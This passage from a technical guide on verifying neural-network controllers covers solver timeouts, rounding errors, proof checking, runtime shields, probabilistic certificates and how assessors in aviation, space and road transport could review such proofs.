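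- **Arrival at the equilibrium.** The system must settle once it enters the ball, which takes a local proof.

Hu and colleagues give such a local proof. They linearize the closed loop at the equilibrium and reject the controller if the linear system is unstable. Otherwise they find a quadratic function that decreases along the linear system's trajectories. At distance r from the equilibrium, the function's rate of change in the real system is at most −(q − Kr)r², which is negative for 0 < r < q/K. The constant q measures how strongly the linear part pulls the state inward, and K comes from a bound on the curvature of the dynamics.

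A trajectory that enters the ball may swing out again before it settles. The ball must therefore fit inside a level set of the quadratic function, which in turn must fit within the radius q/K. This limits how large the excluded ball may be:

| System | Excluded radius | Largest permitted radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model | 0.1 | 0.8277 |
| Iron ball held up by a magnet | 0.04 | 0.0617 |

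dReal verified the remaining states in both cases. At the edge of the magnet's ball, training demanded a rate of fall of only 0.01 × 0.04² = 0.000016, which is below the tolerance. The proof could still succeed, because a small margin allows a false alarm but doesn't guarantee one, and because the learned function may fall faster than training demands.

The local proofs are not fully rigorous, because Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature from samples. For the magnet, the argument fails if the true maximum is more than 54% above the sampled one. The samples also come only from the excluded ball, but the level set that holds the trajectories can extend beyond it. Interval bounds on the curvature over the whole level set would close both gaps. These gaps weaken the claim that the system settles, but not the claim that it stays in any larger level set whose boundary dReal has checked.

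### Timeouts

A single timeout is weak evidence about whether a candidate is valid. In repeated runs by Peruffo and colleagues, Z3 took from 9 to 52 s on the same eight-variable problem, depending on the random seed. With their 60 s limit, a slightly harder problem would have timed out on some seeds and passed on others. Rerunning the query with another seed is worth trying before changing anything else.

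If every run times out, the cause may be the number of state variables, the network or the plant. A few small experiments help to separate them:

- Fix one state variable at a constant. If the time collapses, the number of variables is the main problem.
- Replace the network with a constant command. If the query still times out, the plant or the certificate is to blame.
- Run the check on a small part of the region. If that part passes quickly, splitting the region may be enough.

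The number of neurons that can switch within the states being checked is a better guide to the solver's running time than the size of the network. Inside candidate E in normal mode, the vehicle's first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the solver has one case to consider. A network of 1,000 ReLU neurons, ten of which can switch, has at most 1,024 cases. Counting these neurons before calling the solver takes one pass of bound propagation.

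Smooth activations can't be split into a finite set of linear cases, so the verifier has to bound curves. For tanh neurons in a certificate, Vertovec and colleagues must bound both the neuron's output and its slope. The slope is concave for inputs between about −0.66 and 0.66 and convex outside that range, so its bounds take different forms depending on the input. This adds work for each neuron and each piece of the region.

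### Training for verifiability

Training can make verification easier before the verifier sees the candidate, as the robust navigation network in the 2026 competition showed.

The simplest change is to the loss. Peruffo and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty has no further effect on a sample that just satisfies its condition, since that sample adds nothing to the loss. The resulting candidates barely satisfy the conditions at the samples and are easy to refute between those samples. Peruffo and colleagues added a small reward for samples that satisfy their conditions by a larger margin, and capped it so that training could not improve one condition at the expense of the others.

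They also found that training could reduce the loss without satisfying the flow condition. The condition applied only to samples in a narrow belt around the boundary, and training moved the boundary to where the belt contained no samples. Widening the belt did not prevent this. They therefore replaced the penalty for samples in the belt that failed the condition with a reward for those that passed, so that keeping passing samples in the belt lowers the loss.

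Other conditions can hold by construction and need no checking. Hu and colleagues subtract the network's output at the equilibrium from its output at every state, so the command at the equilibrium is exactly zero. They also pass the command through a tanh and scale the result, so it cannot exceed the actuator's limits. Checking those limits in the solver would have made each query harder to solve.

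Harapanahalli and Coogan go further and include the check in training. For each face of a chosen polytope, their program computes the worst velocity through that face and adds a penalty if it might point outward. The check needs only one evaluation of the bounds per face, so it can run at every training step. Training stops once every face passes, which proves that the region is invariant.

The scaling test uses a row of vehicles that share one controller with three layers of 32 ReLU neurons. Each vehicle adds a position and a velocity, and a disturbance can change its acceleration by up to 10%. "Setup" is the time to compile the program.

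| Vehicles | State variables | Setup, s | Training, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 64 | 58 |
| 16 | 32 | 128 | 170 |
| 22 | 44 | 264 | 408 |
| 28 | 56 | 478 | 1,040 |

The total time grew about 36-fold when the number of variables grew sevenfold, which is roughly quadratic. By comparison, even cutting each of 56 variables in half would produce 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes. The task was favourable, though, because the controller had no goal other than keeping the region invariant, and the designers chose the region's shape in advance.

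In a second experiment, the faster method produced a much smaller region. For a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each physical parameter, its training took 11 s after 139 s of setup. FI-ODE, a 2023 method that verifies samples along the boundary, took 2,758 s, but its region had about 100 times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's region is larger because FI-ODE shapes it during training, while their polytope stays fixed. A smaller region may not contain the initial set, which engineers would need to check before choosing the faster method.

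### When a check passes wrongly

Accepting an invalid region is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because nothing in the log looks wrong. Computers round numbers, so a comparison can come out true when the exact one is false. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.7 gives 0.7999999999999999, so the test "0.1 + 0.7 < 0.8" passes although the two sides are equal. Rounding can also make a true comparison fail, as with "0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3". Sound interval arithmetic rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so the only error rounding can cause is the failure of a true comparison.

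Optimisers add a further risk because they stop when their best solution is close enough to their proven bound. Suppose the largest violation found so far is −0.001 and the proven upper bound is 0.002. The condition is unproven, but a program that checks only the first number reports a pass. The verifier should always use the proven bound.

Rounding also affects the controller. The vehicle's network computes ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, z + 1 rounds to 1 when z is 0.00000003, so the command is 0 instead of 0.00000003. In real arithmetic, the vehicle's position halves at every step and gets arbitrarily close to the target. In single precision, each step also adds an error of up to about 0.00000006, so the vehicle may never get closer than about 0.00000012. A proof of exact convergence would therefore not hold for this code. The proof that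 candidate E is invariant still holds, because its smallest margin is about 80,000 times the rounding error.

Activation functions cause larger differences. Tuncali and colleagues used MATLAB's *tansig*, a faster version of tanh, in their simulations, while dReal used its own definition of tanh. A common fast formula is 2/(1 + e^(−2x)) − 1, which equals tanh x in exact arithmetic but gives 0 in single precision at x = 0.00000001.

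Small embedded processors often compute tanh by interpolating between table entries. With entries 0.1 apart, the error is at most 0.1²/8 times the largest second derivative of tanh, or about 0.001. In a layer of 80 neurons with output weights of 0.5, these errors could add up to nearly 0.04 in the command, which is eight times candidate E's smallest margin.

To handle such a difference, the engineer can either give the verifier the exact formula that the deployed code uses, including the table, or bound the difference and add it to the command as a disturbance. The second option keeps the formula simple but takes up some of the margin. Either way, the verifier needs the stored weights at full precision. A single-precision weight of 0.1 is stored as 0.100000001490116…, and exporting weights with only a few decimals produces a different network.

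### Errors in the solver or the formula

A sound solver can still prove the wrong statement if the formula contains a mistake. The most treacherous mistake is a pair of constraints that contradict each other, because then no state satisfies them and "no solution" follows immediately. Two cheap tests catch many such errors:

- Ask the solver for any state in the region. If it finds none, the formula describes an empty region.
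- Submit a candidate known to be wrong. Candidate B from the worked run, for example, must fail.

These tests can't rule out a bug in the solver. To guard against one, the solver can produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. This proof is needed when the solver reports "no solution", because that claim covers infinitely many states and checking it requires a record of how the solver ruled them out. Anyone can check a counterexample by recomputing the condition at one state.

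For ReLU networks and linear plants, the record can be a tree of cases with a few weights at the end of each branch. For the earlier proof that the network never clips its command to −1 inside candidate E, the record consists of weight 1 for p + v ≤ 0.95 and weight 2 for v ≤ 0.48. Adding the weighted inequalities gives p + 3v ≤ 1.91, while clipping requires p + 3v ≥ 2. The checker only has to multiply and add exact fractions and confirm that the tree covers every case.

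A margin helps the checker as well as the solver. The proof above has a margin of 0.09, so it would still hold if a solver's rounding made the weights slightly inaccurate. A condition that holds with equality has no margin, so a tiny error in the weights can invalidate its proof.

The record for a method that splits the region is the tree of splits. The checker confirms that the pieces cover the whole region and recomputes the bounds on each piece with safe rounding. A record can contain millions of pieces, but the checker can process them one at a time. It should read the weights and the plant's equations from the original files, because a correct proof about a badly translated network does not verify the original network.

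### Diagnosing a failed or suspicious check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many undecided boxes, no confirmed failing state | Loose bounds | Halve the boxes and see where the bound is heading | Keep the command as a function of the state, or split the variable that causes the error |
| The same state returns with a violation of zero or below delta | No margin | Recompute the condition at that state in exact arithmetic | Tighten the candidate, or train with a margin well above delta |
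| Undecided boxes pile up around one point | Equilibrium | Exclude a small ball and run the check again | Prove the ball separately, or check only the boundary |
| Timeouts on some seeds only | Solver heuristics | Repeat with several seeds | Run several seeds in parallel |
| Timeouts on every seed | Too many variables or switching neurons, or a complicated plant | Fix a variable, then replace the network with a constant | Check network and plant separately, or retrain for verifiability |
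| Every candidate passes at once | Contradictory constraints | Ask for any state in the region, and submit a known bad candidate | Correct the formula |
| The check passes, but a simulation leaves the region by a tiny amount | Rounding, or a different activation function | Repeat the step at higher precision and with the deployed code | Round bounds outward, or model the difference as a disturbance |
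| Two solvers disagree | Tolerance or a bug | Recompute the counterexample, and check the other solver's proof record | Accept only results that an independent checker confirms |

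## What the certificate says about the deployed system

A finished certificate proves a statement about a model. For the two-mode vehicle in the worked run, it proves that if the position and velocity both start at no more than 0.3 in absolute value, the position never exceeds 1 in absolute value. In the model, the position and velocity follow the two given formulas. The network has the given weights, reads both variables exactly and acts in the same step, and the actuator clips the command at 1 or, once worn, at 0.5. The proof applies to a real vehicle only if the vehicle meets all these conditions.

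### What voids the proof

A small change to the network's weights can invalidate the certificate. Suppose retraining moves the weight on position from 0.5 to 0.51. At (0.95, 0), which lies in candidate E, the command becomes −0.4845, so the next speed exceeds the region's limit of 0.48. The vehicle is still safe because the region with a speed limit of 0.4875 is invariant for both networks, but showing this for the retrained network requires a new check.

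Sensor errors reduce the margin. If the sensor misreads the velocity by e, the command is wrong by up to 1.5e. Candidate E has a smallest margin of 0.005, so it tolerates a velocity error of only 0.0033. The smaller region at the end of the worked run, with |v| ≤ 0.4 and |p + v| ≤ 0.6, has a margin of 0.1 and tolerates 0.067. An engineer can divide this margin among several sources of error. A velocity error of 0.02 uses 0.03, a position error of 0.02 uses 0.01, and an actuator error of 0.04 uses 0.04, which leaves 0.02 for gusts.

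Delay can drive the vehicle off the track, not just reduce its safety margin. Suppose each command takes effect one step late, and no command acts during the first step. In normal mode, the vehicle then goes from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.3), (0.9, −0.3), (0.6, −1.05), (−0.45, −1.05) and (−1.5, −0.05). It leaves the track at the fifth step, even though the proof covers the network, the plant and the starting state. The remedy is to add the pending command to the state variables and rerun the counterexample-guided loop.

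An unmodelled mode, such as a complete actuator failure, also voids the proof, because the verifier never considered it.

Perception is the hardest condition to check. If the network reads a camera image, the proof needs a formula for the image the camera produces in each state, and nobody has one for a real road. Proofs usually rely on an assumption instead, such as that the perception software estimates the gap to within 2 m. The proof can then cover every estimate in that range. But the 2 m bound comes from tests, and tests in dry daylight don't show that it holds in fog.

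### Using the region as a shield

A shield is a run-time component that replaces the controller's action when the action would leave a verified region. For example, the late-braking cruise controller, with its weight of 0.5, starts with a gap of 60.5 m at 20 m/s and coasts until the gap is 40.5 m. Coasting for another tenth of a second would leave 38.5 m, which is less than the 40 m the car needs to stop, so the shield brakes fully instead.

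Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield from a second, much simpler controller:

1. Search for a short program that imitates the network while avoiding unsafe states. For a pendulum, one such program is a weighted sum of the angle and the angular velocity.
2. Find an invariant region for the program, as a polynomial level set.
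3. If the region misses some initial state, treat that state as a counterexample and synthesise another program with its own region. Repeat until the regions together cover the initial set.
4. At run time, predict the next state under the network's command. If it lies in one of the regions, let the command through. Otherwise use the program whose region contains the present state.

The proof covers only the programs. Each program keeps the system inside its own region, so a safe command is always available, whatever the network proposes. An engineer can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof.

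The experiments covered 15 systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The table shows six of them. "Steps to settle" compares the shielded network with the programs acting alone.

| System | State variables | Unsafe runs without shield | Interventions with shield | Added running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, programs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
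| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every violation. For the pendulum, it intervened in about one step in 77,000. On the platoon, it often had to act several times in a row because the network output another unsafe command right after each correction. On the oscillator, 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision and the rest were unnecessary. The reason to keep the network is that it settled faster than the programs on all 15 systems.

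A more flexible region lets more of the network's commands through but takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on a self-driving task, raising the polynomial's degree from four to eight cut interventions by only 4% but increased the running-time overhead from 7% to 27%.

With the shield, the guarantee no longer depends on the network's weights, but it still depends on predicting the next state from a model and a sensor reading. Delay, sensor error and unmodelled modes can therefore invalidate it, just as they can invalidate an ordinary certificate. The pendulum model is approximate, because Zhu and colleagues replaced its nonpolynomial terms with polynomials and its continuous motion with steps of 0.01 s. If a shove puts the system outside every invariant region, the programs have no verified command for that state.

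When the plant changes, synthesising a new shield can be faster than training a new network. With a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier than the one used in training, the network failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. Zhu and colleagues synthesised a new shield in 581 s that prevented the failures, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 s. This repair depends on someone noticing that the mass has changed.

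### Shields that learn about the plant

A fixed shield must allow for the worst case everywhere. Suppose a train must stop before a given point, and its brakes deliver 1 m/s² on level track. If the steepest descent reduces this deceleration by 0.5 m/s², only 0.5 m/s² is guaranteed, so at 20 m/s the shield must reserve 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 m for stopping. If measurements show that the track ahead reduces the deceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², about 222 m is enough.

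*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of learning part of the proof. The engineer proves safety once, in differential dynamic logic, leaving the bound on the slope as a parameter. At run time, a separate module uses measurements to tighten the bound, which lets the shield permit more actions. The proof requires that a tighter bound never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

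Suppose the measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². For a bound that fails with a probability of at most one in a million, the module must add 4.75 standard deviations, or 0.475 m/s², to a single reading, which is nearly as bad as having no reading. Averaging 25 readings divides this noise allowance by five, to 0.095 m/s². But the readings come from different places, so each one also needs an allowance for how much the slope may have changed since it was taken. Averaging more readings reduces the noise allowance but usually increases the slope allowance.

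To keep the average reliable, the module must choose readings without regard to their values, because a controller that discarded steep readings could derive a false bound. The module also must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle.

Every probabilistic bound spends part of a fixed safety budget. When the budget runs out, the module stops improving its bounds, but the shield keeps working with those it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the initial budget. They compared an adaptive shield, a fixed shield and no shield on four tasks:

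| Task | Final reward, no shield | Final reward, adaptive shield | Final reward, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either kind of shield, during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one and added at most 15% to the running time during training. The four tasks required proofs of 32 statements. Of these, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

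The guarantee holds only in what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, where the plant's equations cover every real transition, the noise has the stated distribution, and the slope changes along the track no faster than the assumed rate. A sensor with a constant bias violates the noise condition, and averaging doesn't remove the bias.

The failure budget also has to cover the whole fleet. Three of the tasks allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode. If each trip counts as an episode, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would be allowed up to 0.01 expected failures per day, or about one every 100 days.

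### Checking the conditions while the system runs

When no verifier can check a certificate over the whole state space, a monitor can check it over the states the system could soon reach. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, motivate this by counting grid points. With 100 points per variable, a grid over six variables has 10¹² points, while a single path needs about 100. The path isn't known in advance, so the monitor checks a cone of possible paths, which requires more points than one path but far fewer than the full grid.

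Their monitor works with certificates made of ReLU neurons. It needs the limits on the commands but not the controller itself:

1. Read the state and compute a cone that encloses every state the system can reach within the look-ahead time.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, continue to the next reading.
3. Otherwise, search between the present state and the unsafe one for a linear piece of the certificate's boundary.
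4. Check the certificate's conditions on that piece, then on neighbouring pieces that the cone touches.
5. If a condition fails, raise a warning and switch to a fail-safe.

The look-ahead must be two control periods longer than the time the fail-safe needs. A check takes up to one period to finish, and its result must remain valid for another period, until the next result arrives. With a control period of 0.1 s, a car that needs 4 s to stop must look 4.2 s ahead.

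The test case was a satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a control period of 0.1 s. The monitor ran on 323 trajectories. The last column gives the average time per step for a look-ahead of 20 s. Where an entry has two numbers, the second is for trajectories with a warning.

| Certificate network | Full check | Warnings, looking 4 s ahead | Warnings, looking 20 s ahead | Time per step, ms |
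|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 | safe, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 4 layers of 8 | safe, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 8 layers of 16 | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 | 4.0 and 7.8 |
| 16 layers of 16 | unsafe, 6 s | 5 | 181 | 4.4 and 8.9 |

The monitor is most useful for the third network, where the full check gave no answer. For the fourth, the full check found the fault in six seconds, before any launch, so it makes sense to try the full check first. A longer look-ahead produces more warnings because the cone covers more of the boundary. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, but the satellite might never reach that point.

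A run-time check guarantees less than a full proof. It covers only the look-ahead, so nobody knows before departure whether the system will finish its task without a warning. It also needs a fail-safe that works from whatever state the system is in when a warning comes. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a system already close to leaving its region may not have enough time. The cone still depends on a model of the plant, although errors have less time to build up over a short look-ahead. The soundness theorem requires every check to finish within one period, but the experiments report average times. An engineer also needs the longest time, because the monitor may have many pieces to check near the boundary.

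### Proving a probability instead of certainty

If the noise is unbounded, no useful region is certain to contain the system. A certificate can instead bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set. It uses a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most γ on the initial set. From any safe state, B can increase by at most c on average in one step.

If we freeze each run when it first becomes unsafe, the average of B over all possible runs after T steps is at most γ + cT. If a share q of the runs has become unsafe by then, those runs alone contribute at least q to the average. So the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is at most γ + cT.

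For example, suppose a vehicle's distance x from its target halves at every step, and a random gust then adds noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The vehicle starts within 0.1 of the target and is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more. With B = x², γ is 0.01 and c is 0.0004, so the probability of a failure within 100 steps is at most 5%. With B = x⁴, the bound falls to about 0.016%. The first bound uses only the mean and variance of the noise, but the second assumes a normal distribution and is wrong if real gusts have more extreme values than that.

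Both bounds grow with time, and no other function could avoid this entirely. Under normally distributed noise, every step carries a tiny chance of a fatal gust, so the vehicle will eventually fail if it runs forever. A probability in a safety case means little unless it is stated with the time it covers. Samari and colleagues note that the bound can hold without a time limit when the average of B never rises, which is the case c = 0.

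### Certificates from data

A certificate can also be based on recorded steps when the plant's equations are unavailable. Samari and colleagues divide these guarantees into three kinds, each based on a different assumption in place of the missing equations.

Suppose a fixed candidate satisfies its step condition at 13,809 states drawn independently and at random. If the condition failed on at least 0.1% of states, weighted by the sampling distribution, the chance of this result would be at most 0.999 to the power 13,809, or about one in a million. An engineer can therefore be 99.9999% confident that the condition fails on less than 0.1% of states. If the candidate was fitted to the same samples, this confidence requires more of them. Even then, the failing states might lie on every trajectory, and if the system can leave the region through them, the region is not invariant.

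A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a quantity can change per unit of distance, so checking a grid of sampled states can also cover the states between them. If a condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at a sampled state and L is 2, it holds at every state within 0.05. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, samples can be 0.1 apart, and a range of width 2 needs 20 points per variable. That makes 400 samples for two variables and 64 million for six. In a plant without noise, the result is certain rather than probabilistic.

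The proof then depends on the Lipschitz constant L. The steepest change found in the data is only a lower limit on L, because a steeper one may lie between two samples. If the true constant is 4, the samples cover only half the distance and the proof has gaps. A plant that jumps when it changes mode has no Lipschitz constant across the jump, so a hybrid system needs a separate grid for each mode. The engineer must also be able to start the system at every grid point, which Samari and colleagues consider practical mainly in a simulator.

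The third kind needs much less data because the engineer knows the form of the equations. Wooding and colleagues, whose certificates allow temporary rises, assume that the next state is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. Their hardest example has six candidate terms, such as e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁), and a single trajectory of seven samples is enough to recover the dynamics. The learner and the SMT solver then work with the recovered model.

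Fitting a model to exact readings can recover the true dynamics, but a small sensor error can cause a much larger prediction error. Suppose x′ = ax + bx², and a run gives the values 1, 0.6 and 0.336. The two steps give the equations a + b = 0.6 and 0.6a + 0.36b = 0.336, whose solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. If the sensor had read 0.346 for the last value, the solution would be a = 0.542 and b = 0.058. At x = 2, this second model predicts 1.317 instead of the true next value of 1.4, so an error of 0.01 in one reading causes an error of 0.083 in the prediction.

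Wooding and colleagues assume exact measurements and a list of candidate terms that includes every term in the system's true equations, though they point to earlier work that could extend the method to noisy data. They tested it on simulated systems, where both assumptions hold by design. On a real machine, if the list lacked a friction term, the solver would prove a property of a model that doesn't match the machine. Runs not used in the fit can reveal such an error but can't rule it out.

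### Using a proof in aviation, space and road transport

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal dates from November 2025, and its subjects include AI assurance, human factors and ethics (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The consultation lasts three months, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

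The agency's summary gives aims and scope but doesn't specify a verification method. A manufacturer therefore can't infer from it that an invariant region would satisfy a requirement, and would have to agree with the assessor on what the proof would be evidence for.

The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works together with them. In such systems, a person stands between the network's output and the aircraft, so the closed loop includes that person. In the competition benchmark where a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, the verification result depended on how the pilot was assumed to respond. An assessor should ask which pilot responses the proof allows for, and whether they include a late response or none at all.

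Space applications suit a full proof because the equations of motion are well known and the task often has a definite end. Mismatches between the model and the real spacecraft are more likely to come from the thrusters, the sensors or simplifications in the model. For instance, the satellite model of Henzinger and colleagues is linearized, so a proof for a real approach would need a bound on the linearization error.

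Road vehicles are harder to verify because they operate in more modes and depend more on perception. A proof about the whole vehicle would require a mathematical description of the camera's inputs, which nobody can yet give. A proof about a shield that uses measured gaps and speeds is more realistic, and the vehicle's maker can update the network without redoing the proof. The assessor can then concentrate on the sensors, the brakes and the timing.

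In all three sectors, the assessor can test the model directly against recorded trips. For each recorded step, the assessor computes the next state from the model and compares it with the state the machine reached. If the difference exceeds the disturbance that the proof allows, even once, the machine has left the conditions of the proof. Thousands of steps within the limit support the model under the conditions of those trips.

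An assessor should ask to see:

- **The statement.** One paragraph that gives the initial set, the unsafe set, the modes, the disturbances, the control period and the time the claim covers, in physical units.
- **The identity of the network.** A digital fingerprint that matches the weights the verifier read to those in the machine. For a shield, the same for its program and region.
- **The margin budget.** The smallest margin of each condition, and how much of it sensor error, actuator error and arithmetic take up.
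- **The source of each limit.** The tests behind the assumed sensor error and the longest delay, with the weather, wear and temperatures they covered.
- **The excluded modes.** A list of faults and conditions that the model leaves out, with the reason for each and what detects it in operation.
- **The comparison with recorded trips.** The largest difference between prediction and measurement, and where it occurred.
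- **The fallback.** A proof that it works from every state in which it may take over, and the longest time it needs to do so.
- **The intervention log.** How often a shield or monitor acted, and whether the rate is rising, since a rise may mean that the plant has changed.
- **The probability budget.** If the claim is probabilistic, the assumed noise, the number of trips it covers and the total for the fleet.
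- **The basis for any data-driven claim.** How the engineer justified the Lipschitz constant or the list of terms, other than by the data used for the proof.
- **The proof record.** The result of an independent checker that read the original weights and equations.
- **The rule for changes.** Which updates to software, sensors or hardware require a new proof, and who decides.
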